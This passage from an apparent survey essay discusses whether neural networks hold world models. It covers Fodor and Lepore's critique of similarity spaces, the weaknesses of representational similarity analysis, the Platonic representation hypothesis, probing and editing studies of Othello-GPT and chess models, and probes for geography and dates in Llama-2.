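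Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, object that things are only ever similar in some respect. If we replaced the nose-width dimension of a face space with the weight of the face's owner, distances in the space would no longer predict which faces look alike. We therefore need to know what the dimensions mean before a position on them can mean anything. Defining the dimensions by position in a further space would start a regress. Churchland answered that they get their meaning from causal links to the world. Fodor and Lepore then ask why, if causal links can give a "redness" dimension its content, they couldn't give the concept of a dog its content directly.

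Fodor and Lepore also ask how to compare people whose spaces have different dimensions. One person may think of Nebraska as about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while another has never heard of Guadalajara. Churchland replied in 1998 with a method developed by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell. Like representational similarity analysis, it compares distances between activations, and it had shown that networks with different numbers of units reach similar patterns when they learn the same task. Fodor and Lepore answer that these dimensions are units of a network, not features of the things it represents. The method may show that two networks are in similar states, but it takes a further argument to show that similar states have similar contents.

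The network's matrix matches the ages of four cousins aged 2, 4, 7 and 11 as well as it matches the four colours. The six differences between the cousins' ages are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9 years, the same figures as the distances between the colours. Removing the labels doesn't rule out the cousins. Because all six distances differ, only one pairing of cousins with colours preserves them, with red as the youngest cousin and green as the oldest, and an algorithm like the one used on GPT-4 could find it.

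Churchland's defenders can reply that four items are too few. The 330 chips have 54,285 distances in three dimensions, and no family is likely to match those by accident. This answers the charge of coincidence well and is a reason to prefer large, varied sets of items. But more items cannot rule out a match with the statistics of colour words, which should resemble colour space because people tend to write in similar ways about colours that look similar.

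### How the method can mislead

The choice of items can make two very different systems look the same. Suppose the test images are two red circles and two blue squares. One system responds only to colour and the other only to shape, but both treat the circles as identical, the squares as identical, and the two groups as different. Their matrices correlate perfectly. If the images are instead a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square, the correlation drops to −0.5. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that wrong inferences about mechanism could explain why studies using the method contradict each other about whether networks process images as primates do.

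The distance measure matters just as much. The table used straight-line distance, but many researchers prefer cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two lists of numbers. The lists for "red" (1, 1) and "green" (4, 5) point in almost the same direction, so the pair that was farthest apart becomes the closest, and tau falls from 0.87 to −0.20 even though the network hasn't changed. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the literature as "hopelessly replete with competing methods" for measuring similarity.

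A network's behaviour doesn't settle the choice either. If we multiply one activation by 10 and divide the weights that read it by 10, every output stays the same, but the distances change. Loyola and colleagues mention that CKA can also change under transformations that leave a model's behaviour unchanged. Exploitation depends on the relation that later layers respond to, which may not be any of the standard distances.

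Distances also give most weight to whatever varies most. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues have reported that when networks are trained to compute a simple feature and a complicated one equally well, the simple one tends to account for more of the variation in their activations. If two inputs differ by 3 along the direction for the simple feature and by 1 along the direction for the complicated feature, the simple feature accounts for nine tenths of the squared distance. Two systems could then have nearly identical matrices even if only one of them computed the complicated feature. Fodor and Lepore give an example of a small difference that matters, although they use it for another purpose. A landscape with a hungry tiger in it may be very similar to one without, but an animal's life depends on telling them apart.

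### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that different networks are converging on the same similarity structure. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that the hypothesis treats images, texts and other data as projections of one underlying reality, and says that capable models come to approximate the statistical structure of that reality. The main evidence is that networks with different designs, training data and kinds of input place the same items close together, and that this overlap grows as the networks improve.

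In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that part of this trend comes from the measurements, because common scores rise as networks get bigger. Width alone can have a large effect. For example, if we give 500 items random, unrelated activations in two networks, the simplest version of CKA will average about 0.17 when each network has 100 activations per item and about 0.89 when each has 4,096. With so many activations, all the random lists are about equally far apart, so the two tables of similarities look alike. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers often report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs that could match by chance. Two networks with 12 layers have 144 pairs, while two with 40 layers have 1,600.

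To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues randomly permuted the data to estimate the score expected by chance. After the correction, the convergence in measures of overall structure largely disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbours remained, but not agreement about how far apart those neighbours are. The network in the colour example matches human vision in this limited way, since each colour has the same nearest neighbour in both columns of the table but at a different distance. Gröger and colleagues named the weaker claim, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

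The correction may go too far. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that applying it to the best score over many layers can remove a trend in overall structure, so they regard global convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the disputed measures differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they cover only neighbours or everything. The finding that neighbours increasingly agree is therefore fairly secure, but the stronger claim of a single shared geometry is not.

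It is also unclear what the networks are converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus about what that is. Two language models may match simply because they learned from much the same text, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces some of the best-known geometric patterns to how often words occur together. A match between a language model and a network trained only on images is more interesting, because word counts cannot have shaped the image network directly. The most likely common source is the things that people both photograph and write about.

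Even this would show only where the structure came from. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a criterion for what fixes content, people who rely on the hypothesis risk mistaking spurious correlation for representation, and that the hypothesis may need an analysis based on how the networks use their states. Most of the evidence also concerns maps. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers had studied convergence in vision and language but barely examined networks that predict how states change under actions.

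### From agreement to content

If two similarity matrices agree on a large and varied set of items, and their agreement is higher than a properly shuffled baseline, that is good evidence that the two systems draw similar distinctions among those items. The match also makes a common cause likely. But it doesn't show which domain the states are about, or whether either system uses the distances between its states.

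Kriegeskorte himself accepts the second point. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, hold that calling brain activity a representation implies that later processing uses it, which researchers can test by manipulating the activity. We could similarly ask a language model whether orange looks more like red or green, then move its activations for "orange" towards those for "green". If the model compares distances between activations to answer, it should start to choose green, and moving the activations for other colours should change its answers in the same way.

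"Black" and "white" would suit Williams's proposed test for separating the world from word statistics, because the words constantly occur together but the colours look nothing alike. Neither Abdou and colleagues nor Loyola and colleagues ran experiments of these kinds, though Loyola and colleagues list interventions as future work.

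## Do networks trained on board games represent the board?

Board games are better test material than colour words because their rules determine the position after every move and which moves would be legal if one piece were different. Researchers can therefore edit a network's activations and compare its output with a definite answer. With colour words, nobody can say exactly what a network should output if it mistook orange for green. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained transformers on chess games and used simple prompts to test whether the networks kept track of the pieces. This work led another group to look for a representation of the board inside a network trained on Othello, a simpler game.

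### Why Othello is hard to follow from the moves

Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change to that player's colour. Lines can run in any of eight directions, so one move can flip several lines.

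Suppose one row of an Othello board has a white disc on A, a black disc on B, and white discs on C, D and E. Black plays F, which traps C, D and E and turns them black. White then plays G, which traps everything from B to F and turns it white. The two moves cause eight flips, including one of the disc Black placed on F, but a list of moves records only "F, G".

The list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but finding out who owns them takes a lot of work. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained programs to guess the board from who had placed each disc and how long ago, without working out any flips. The programs got 80% of all squares right but only 64% of the occupied ones.

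### Finding the board and editing it

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network now known as Othello-GPT. (Three of them, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, later proposed the definition of a world model described earlier.) Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 512 activations at each position. Each token names one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The researchers gave the network no rules and no board, and nothing in the tokens indicates that B4 is next to C4. They trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games made up of random legal moves. Random play involves no strategy, so the second version in effect had to learn which moves were legal.

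The network trained on synthetic games chose an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the one trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and retrained the network, which then had an error rate of 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, while nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, a nonlinear probe might compute the board itself rather than read it from the network's activations. But the same kind of probe was still wrong on about 25% of squares when applied to an untrained network, whose activations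 also carry some information about the moves, so the trained network had apparently done most of the computation.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers edited it. They chose a disc, such as a white one on E6, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported it as black. Because later layers can undo an edit to a single layer, they repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards. If the edited board had 10 legal moves, they compared those with the network's top 10 predictions. Each wrong prediction counted as two errors, because the network had included an illegal move and left out a legal one.

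Across 1,000 test cases, the network's predictions after the edit averaged 0.12 errors. Without the edit, they would have averaged 2.68 errors against the same boards. The method worked even better on 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, averaging 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it.

This is strong evidence that the board information affects the output, because a random disturbance would be very unlikely to produce the right set of legal moves for a particular altered board. The impossible boards also rule out the explanation that the edit merely made the network respond as it would to some other game in its training data. Making the internal board less accurate also made the network worse at its task in the way that the inaccuracy predicted, since moves that fit the altered board will often be illegal in the game actually being played.

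### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that this conclusion depended on how the discs were labelled. They trained linear probes on the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it was the opponent's. The probes' accuracy at the best layer rose from 75% to 99.6%.

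A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. If $c$ is 1 for black and −1 for white, then

$$c = m \times t.$$

A linear probe can add $m$ and $t$ but can't multiply them. The disc is black when $(m,t)$ is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and white when it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The two black pairs add up to (0, 0), and so do the two white ones, so no weighted sum can separate black from white, as with the two-step walks on the ring. A linear probe could still find the empty squares. If half the squares are empty and the probe guesses the colour of the rest at random, it will get about 75% right, almost exactly what the black-and-white probes achieved.

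The new labels also made editing simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into the mover's own, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction to the activations once at each layer. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

Someone who had tried only linear probes with black-and-white labels could have concluded that the network had no simple code for the board. Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". People watching a game see black and white, but the network handles both players' turns, and which moves are legal depends only on which discs belong to the player about to move. The legal moves therefore stay the same if we swap the colour of every disc and also switch whose turn it is.

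Researchers changed the mapping until they found a good match, but their choice was much more constrained than in Newman's objection, where any relation that fits the objects will do. They compared two simple labellings, each fixed by the rules of the game, and tested the better one on new games and by intervention. The choice of labelling also affects the content of the representation. The activations are best read as "C4 belongs to the player about to move" rather than "C4 is black", because later layers respond to changes described in terms of the player about to move.

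Garg's comparison shows that this result is not trivial. With the "mine" and "yours" labels, the guesses that ignore flips reach 81%, while a linear probe on the network reaches 99%, closing 92% of the gap between those guesses and a perfect score. This is good evidence that the network follows the flips. The early linear probes, which used black-and-white labels, provided no such evidence, because a linear probe with those labels scores 74%, less than the guesses achieve without using the network.

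### Decodable but not always used

A small network seems able to encode much of the board without using it to choose moves. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained Othello networks of several sizes. Even a single-layer network chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe on its activations recovered about 91% of the squares. But when the researchers changed the activations to represent a different board, the network's predictions did not change accordingly. A four-layer network did respond to such edits, much as an eight-layer one did.

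In the eight-layer network, editing a single layer worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect, although the probe was 99.5% accurate there. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network has already used its representation of the board before those layers. Probe accuracy alone would therefore have been a poor way to choose which layer to edit when testing whether the network uses that representation.

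They also suspected that the network relied on "surface statistics" late in the game, when few moves remain. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onwards, the network often settled on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the whole board became correct. By then the board is filling up and most empty squares are becoming legal, so a simple rule such as "choose an empty square surrounded by discs" might often be enough. Yet editing the board representation still worked after move 30, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The two groups edited different numbers of layers, which may explain why one found a weaker effect. Most likely, the network uses both shortcuts and its board representation, and depends on the representation less in some positions than in others.

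### A patchwork of local rules

The probes and edits show that the network computes the state of the board and then uses it, but they don't show how it does either. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues tried to reverse-engineer both steps in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024). They found many rules of thumb for small parts of the board, but no general procedure for flipping discs.

One such rule concerns four neighbouring squares, A4 to D4. If the opponent has played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its estimates for B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent. This is often right, because a move on A4 may well have flipped the discs next to it. But the rule also applies when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then have to correct the mistake. The network's estimates for many squares go up and down from layer to layer, as we would expect if many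 unreliable rules were contributing.

The second step looks similar. There are 1,036 lines of discs that can make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. For example, G1 is legal if it is empty, F1 belongs to the opponent and E1 belongs to the mover. Lin and colleagues found individual neurons in the network's feed-forward layers that become active when any of a few such lines for one particular move is present. In three of the later layers, these neurons identified 75% of the lines almost perfectly, and 91% by a looser standard.

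Turning off such a neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of the move in question by only 1.5 percentage points on average and barely changed the other squares. In the final layer, it *raised* the probability by 15 points, so these neurons seem to suppress some moves. The researchers call their work an interim report and accept that the network might also have learned a single compact procedure. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, later used decision trees to automate the search for neurons that follow rules, and also describe a network that first updates the board and then predicts moves from it.

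### Can a patchwork exploit a board?

The local rules in Othello-GPT are evidence against one compact procedure for finding legal moves, but not against an internal board. A referee who has never understood Othello could check each move against a printed list of all 1,036 lines, but would still need an accurate board to use the list. If someone secretly turned over a disc, the referee would allow the wrong moves. Similarly, turning over a disc in Othello-GPT's internal board leads it to predict the wrong moves.

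The rules also respond to relations. The neuron for G1 requires an empty square, an opponent's disc and the mover's own disc, in that order along a line. None of these states makes the move legal by itself. Li and colleagues measured how much each square affected the top prediction, and in nearly every case the squares needed to make the move legal had the most effect. The relevant relation is ownership. Two discs have matching states in the activations if they have the same owner and opposite states if they don't.

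Shea's requirement that this sensitivity be systematic is harder to meet. The network seems to have separate neurons for a trapped line next to G1 and one next to C5, which resembles the railway network with a stored answer for every pair of stations. But each of the 1,036 patterns involves only a few squares and applies regardless of what is on the others. No table could hold a separate answer for each of the $3^{60}$ (about $4\times10^{28}$) arrangements of the 60 playable squares alone. The sensitivity is therefore general across arrangements of the rest of the board, though perhaps not across places on it. This is enough for the network to exploit a match in ownership, but not to show that it has a general concept of trapping a line.

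It is less clear that the activations also mirror the *layout* of the board. The network could store the fact that E1, F1 and G1 lie in a row entirely in the connections to the G1 neuron. Similarly, a person can play from a written list of pieces and squares if they know which squares are next to each other. Li and colleagues plotted the directions their probes had found and saw a shape somewhat like a grid. But probes on an untrained network produced a jumbled version of it, and the researchers did not test whether later layers use the distances. Othello-GPT's board is therefore not yet comparable to a rat's map, in which a relation among the cells seems to stand for distance.

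Editing the board also reveals little about how the network computes it, because an edit supplies the finished board and bypasses the rules that normally produce it. The network's success on impossible boards shows that its rules for legal moves work in unfamiliar positions, but its rules for tracking flips might still fail in positions that are rare in the training data. Lin and colleagues suspect that such failures explain the network's occasional illegal moves.

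### Chess and larger language models

A network trained on synthetic Othello games has little to learn except the rules. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a model on real chess games to predict the next character of the game record. Linear probes recovered the board from the model's activations, and editing this internal representation changed the model's moves. The model had also learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps it predict moves because strong and weak players choose differently. Adding a vector for high skill to the model's activations improved its win rate by up to 2.6 times.

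Because the model encodes skill, it represents something about the people who produced the data as well as the position they were playing. The higher win rate shows that this information affects the output, but it is a less specific test than predicting the exact legal moves on an edited board. Board edits are especially important in chess because real games contain familiar openings that a model could memorise.

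In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) examined whether the Othello result depends on one small network by training seven language models on Othello moves: GPT-2, T5, BART, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of synthetic games, each model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining on ordinary text did not improve performance overall and sometimes worsened it. On championship games, GPT-2's error rate was 5.6% when trained from scratch and 13.6% when pretrained on text.

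Yuan and Søgaard learned a linear mapping from one model's activations to another's and measured how similar the two sets then were, rather than decoding the board from these models. In seven comparisons on synthetic games, the average similarity was between 74% and 93% when the method could use matching positions, and between 73% and 97% when it had to infer the matches. In some example positions, the square whose vector was closest to that of the predicted move was also next to it on the board.

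Yuan and Søgaard regard the high similarity between their models as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. But it is weaker on the points that matter most here, because the comparison matches models with one another and not with the board. The models could agree because they encode the move number or the recent moves in similar ways. The models in this comparison had also learned from only 20,000 games, and 24 to 38% of their top predictions on synthetic games were still illegal, depending on the model. Models can evidently be highly similar without having learned Othello well. Yuan and Søgaard also made no edits to the activations. Their study does establish that very different models can learn to make legal moves from the same data.

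### One network, two sets of rules

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) varied the game. In one version, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In another, a move removes the trapped discs, and a player may move to any square next to one of their own discs. A third version keeps the rules of Othello but scrambles the names of the squares. They trained some networks on a single game and others on an equal mixture of two, with 20 million sequences from each. Every network's predictions were close to the best possible.

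They first tested whether a network trained on two games represents two separate boards. For each game, they trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", then compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was about 0.95 between ordinary Othello and the game with fewer flips, but only about 0.67 between ordinary Othello and the game with removals.

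The researchers then used the probe from one game to edit the board in the other. This worked nearly as well as using the game's own probe, even for the two games whose probes were only moderately alike. Geometry helps explain why. When two directions have a cosine of 0.67, a push along one also moves the activations 67% as far along the other. If the rest of the push doesn't affect later layers, a somewhat larger push will have the same effect as one along the correct direction.

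Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network has a shared code for the board. This is plausible, because unrelated directions would have had almost no effect. However, they pushed the activations at all eight layers at once, which they acknowledge may have been more than necessary, and a strong push can hide differences that a gentle one would reveal. The result shows more clearly that two probes can differ noticeably while affecting the same later processing, so the angle between them is a poor measure of whether a network uses one structure or two.

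The version with scrambled names gives better evidence that the shared structure is abstract, meaning that the code for the board does not depend on which token names which square. Its probes initially had a similarity of only 0.03 to the ordinary ones. A single rotation of the whole space at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random probes treated the same way. Rotating the network's activations at any layer but the last while it processed an ordinary game also made it predict the right moves under the scrambled names almost perfectly.

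Sometimes the same list of moves is legal in two games but leads to different boards. For ordinary Othello and the game with fewer flips, a small circuit in the network's fourth and fifth layers encodes which game is more likely, mainly for squares where the two games differ. The researchers gave the network sequences that could belong to either game and measured the total probability it assigned to next moves legal in only one of them. Normally, 48% of that total went to moves legal only in ordinary Othello. Steering the circuit raised the share to 68% or lowered it to 1%, while steering a comparable part of the same layer had no effect. The researchers trained each network only once, so the circuit's exact location may vary, but the finding that the network represents a shared board and uses a separate switch for the rules is well supported.

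### From boards to rules of change

Most of this evidence concerns current positions. The philosophical paper *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes the target to be the game's dynamics, which consist of a process that updates the board and a rule about which moves are legal. The process and the rule need different evidence, because a network can apply the legality rule to a given board, as the neurons for G1 seem to do, without representing how one board turns into the next.

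There is some evidence that the network encodes changes to the board as well as positions, and that it uses some of this information. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for each square that shows whether the latest move flipped its disc. When they subtracted this direction for one flipped disc, the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if that disc had not flipped. The errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, a clear effect but weaker than editing the network's representation of the board directly.

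*MetaOthello* adds an intervention on the rules the network applies. After a sequence of moves that was legal both in ordinary Othello and in the game with removals, the network mostly computed the ordinary board, and a probe for the other game's board was only 67% accurate. Chawla and colleagues then pushed the second-layer activations towards the game with removals, and that probe's accuracy in the fifth layer rose to 77%. The intervention made the network compute a somewhat different board from the same moves. This is the most direct evidence here that a network encodes something about how moves change the board, although ten percentage points is a modest improvement.

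Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for signs of illegal moves in Othello-GPT's activations. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of illegal move: moves to occupied squares, moves that trap no opposing discs, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. The activations also tended to change by an unusual amount around an illegal move. A detector based on this change scored a random illegal move higher than a random legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

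The probe results are less surprising than they look, because legality is close to what Othello-GPT's task already requires it to output. Cao and colleagues also leave causal tests to future work. Their results show that the network's activations contain information about rule violations, but not that the network has a model of what each move does.

As with the walker on the ring, a more direct test would be to edit the board after one move and check whether the next move flips the right discs. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues measured the network's predictions immediately after the edit. Othello-GPT might well fail the more direct test. Information passes only upwards through a transformer's layers, so when the network processes the next move, its first six layers can't use a board that it finished in the sixth. With eight layers and up to 60 moves, it can't update a finished board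 one move at a time. It can reuse partial results from earlier moves, but it has to complete the board again each time.

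## Do language models store maps and timelines or only word statistics?

Ordinary text already contains some geography, unlike a list of Othello moves, which contains no picture of the board. People mention Lyon alongside Marseille far more often than alongside Osaka. When researchers find a map inside a language model, we therefore need to know how much of it was already in the word counts.

### Coordinates and dates in Llama-2

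Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract "an actual map of the world" from Meta's Llama-2 and a family of smaller language models called Pythia. Others had already trained these models on general text, and Gurnee and Tegmark fitted only the probes. Williams mistakenly writes that they trained the models on a tailored dataset. The mistake matters because coordinates would be much less surprising in a model trained on texts about locations.

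They compiled six lists of names with known coordinates or dates, ran each name through the models and recorded the activations at its last token. The probes were linear, with a penalty on large coefficients to discourage memorisation. The table gives $R^2$ for names outside the probes' training data, using activations from about 60% of the way through the layers.

| Names | Number of names | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
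|---|---|---|---|
| Places around the world | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Small neural networks did little better than linear probes, so the information seems to be linearly decodable. Asking for a place's latitude and longitude in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores. The low scores for New York are unsurprising, since that list contains many schools, bridges and housing projects that few people write about.

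To check whether their probes were only picking up each place's country, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probes' training. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. A perfect probe scores 0, and chance is 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for places in countries left out of training. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this only weak evidence that the model itself contains the geometry, because information about larger regions could produce the same result.

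They also found single neurons that track places or dates. In Llama-2-7B, they fixed one "time neuron" at various values while the model completed sentences saying that a song, a film or a book "was written in 19", and the predicted decade changed for all three. Turning off one "space neuron" worsened predictions most where the next word was a code for a type of climate, such as tropical savanna. Turning off another often worsened them most where the next word was "Europe". These neurons therefore affect the output, but the space neurons' contribution looks more like a region or a climate than a pair of coordinates.

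Gurnee and Tegmark claim only that the models have "basic ingredients" of a world model. Their results cover where things are and when they happened, not how actions change things.

### Moving cities to the wrong place

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model uses its coordinates. They asked GPT-Neo, an early open model with 1.3 billion weights, to complete sentences of the form "Paris is located in the country of". They changed the activations for the city's name at the 12th layer in 80 small steps, each of which moved the probe's prediction towards or away from the city's true coordinates.

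| Direction of the edit | Change in accuracy | Change in how often the right country was among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the true coordinates | +0.2 percentage points | +0.4 percentage points |
| Away from them | −49.6 percentage points | −69.8 percentage points |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already about as good as it could be, so better coordinates could help little. This may be right, but the edits towards and away from the target also differ greatly in size. With a linear probe and squared error, each step changes the remaining error by a fixed percentage. At 10% per step, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to almost nothing after 80 steps towards the target, but grows to about 20,000 degrees after 80 steps away from it. No real city name produces such activations, and the model could fail on them for reasons unrelated to geography. Chen and colleagues found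 in a related test that random noise did no harm, but this is reassuring only if the noise was as large as the outward edits.

For that related test, the researchers trained a classifier to read a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. When they pushed the activations for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, as if Tokyo had moved across a map. The changes were too small to alter the classifier's answer.

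However, a model that stored only country labels would respond the same way. A latitude probe built from such labels gives each label a weight equal to the country's latitude. Pushing the activations south along the probe's direction therefore strengthens the labels of southern countries and weakens those of northern ones. A westward push likewise strengthens western labels and weakens eastern ones, and the two together favour South America over East Asia. These edits show that something correlated with location affects the answer. Testing whether it is more precise than a country label would require a question that can't be answered from the country alone, such as whether Lille is north of Marseille.

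### How word counts produce circles and maps

Months, years and places form orderly patterns in many language models. Karkada and colleagues derive these patterns from word counts alone. They start with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ close together and $P_i$ the overall frequency of word $i$. The table

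$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Standard methods for making word vectors approximately find a vector $w_i$ for each word such that the product $w_i \cdot w_j$ (multiply matching entries and add) reproduces $M_{ij}$.

The central assumption is a symmetry: how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are. January should appear with March about as often as June appears with August. Karkada and colleagues found that this holds well in Wikipedia.

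Number the months from 0 to 11, and write $C(d)$ for the entry of $M$ for two months that are $d$ months apart around the year. Now take a wave with $k$ cycles per year and multiply the table by it:

$$\sum_j C(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi k j}{12} = \lambda_k \cos\frac{2\pi k i}{12}, \qquad \lambda_k = \sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k d}{12}.$$

To see why, replace $j$ with $i-d$ and expand the cosine. This also produces a sine term, but it cancels because the gap from January to March is the same as the gap from March to January. The table thus returns the same wave, multiplied by a number $\lambda_k$, which makes the wave an eigenvector of the table. The same holds for sine waves. A symmetric table can be rebuilt from its eigenvectors, so vectors that reproduce this one can use the waves as their coordinates:

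$$w_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{6}}\left[\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin\frac{2\pi i}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos\frac{4\pi i}{12},\ \dots\right]$$

The first two coordinates put the months on a circle, 30 degrees apart and in calendar order. They account for most of the variation among the vectors when $C$ declines smoothly with the distance between months. For example, if $C$ is 1.5 for a month with itself and falls by 0.5 with each month of distance, reaching −1.5 for months half a year apart, the first two coordinates account for 83% of the variation.

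Years don't wrap around, so their waves differ slightly and the first two coordinates form an open curve. A linear probe can still recover the date, because adding waves of different frequencies can approximate a straight line. In the simplest version of the theory, one wave gives an $R^2$ of 0.61, three give 0.83 and ten give 0.94. The same reasoning extends to two dimensions. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence depends only on distance on the map. The patterns they predicted resembled those in Wikipedia word vectors and in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

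Karkada and colleagues found that the circle of months survived when they set every table entry for a pair of months to zero, the value it would have if months occurred independently. The paper's abstract describes removing all sentences that mention two months, but the experiment edited the table instead. The new vectors approximately reproduced the erased values. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

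Their explanation is a latent variable, a quantity that the text doesn't record but that affects many words. Here it is the time of year, $t$. "Ski" is more common in texts about winter, and so is "December". If each word $i$ has a favourite season $t_i$, and its frequency rises and falls around that season by the same rule, then averaging over the year gives

$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,[1 + K(t_i - t_j)],$$

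where $K$ depends only on the gap between the two words' seasons. The symmetry is now a consequence and no longer an assumption. The value of $\lambda$ for the yearly wave also grows with the number of seasonal words, while deleting the months' entries changes only 144 numbers, so the circle hardly moves.

The theory covers static vectors, but language models can also use context to adjust a word's vector. The static vector for "May" lies off the circle formed by the other months because "may" is also a verb. When Gemma processed the prompt "The month of the year is May", the vector for "May" moved toward its place on the circle from layer to layer.

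### How far static vectors get

If word counts can produce a map, static vectors are the natural control for probing studies. They are also relevant to whether Gurnee and Tegmark's models contain a "learned" world model in the sense of Li and colleagues. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) fitted the same kind of probe to static vectors for the same places and historical figures.

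Predictions from the average of the word vectors in a name had an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death, depending on the set of vectors. Some of the clues have little to do with geography. The vectors for names of eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those for western places are closer to those for American universities such as Purdue.

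An average doesn't distinguish London in England from London in Ontario, so Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article. The table compares these vectors with two language models on the names that have their own article.

| Source of the vectors | $R^2$ for latitude and longitude | Median error | $R^2$ for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the words in the name | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
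| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 and 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Static vectors nearly match Llama-2-7B at predicting year of death. On places, whether they match Pythia depends on the score. Their $R^2$ is about the same, but Pythia's median error is half as large. $R^2$ is very sensitive to large errors, so Pythia is probably much closer on most places and very wrong about some.

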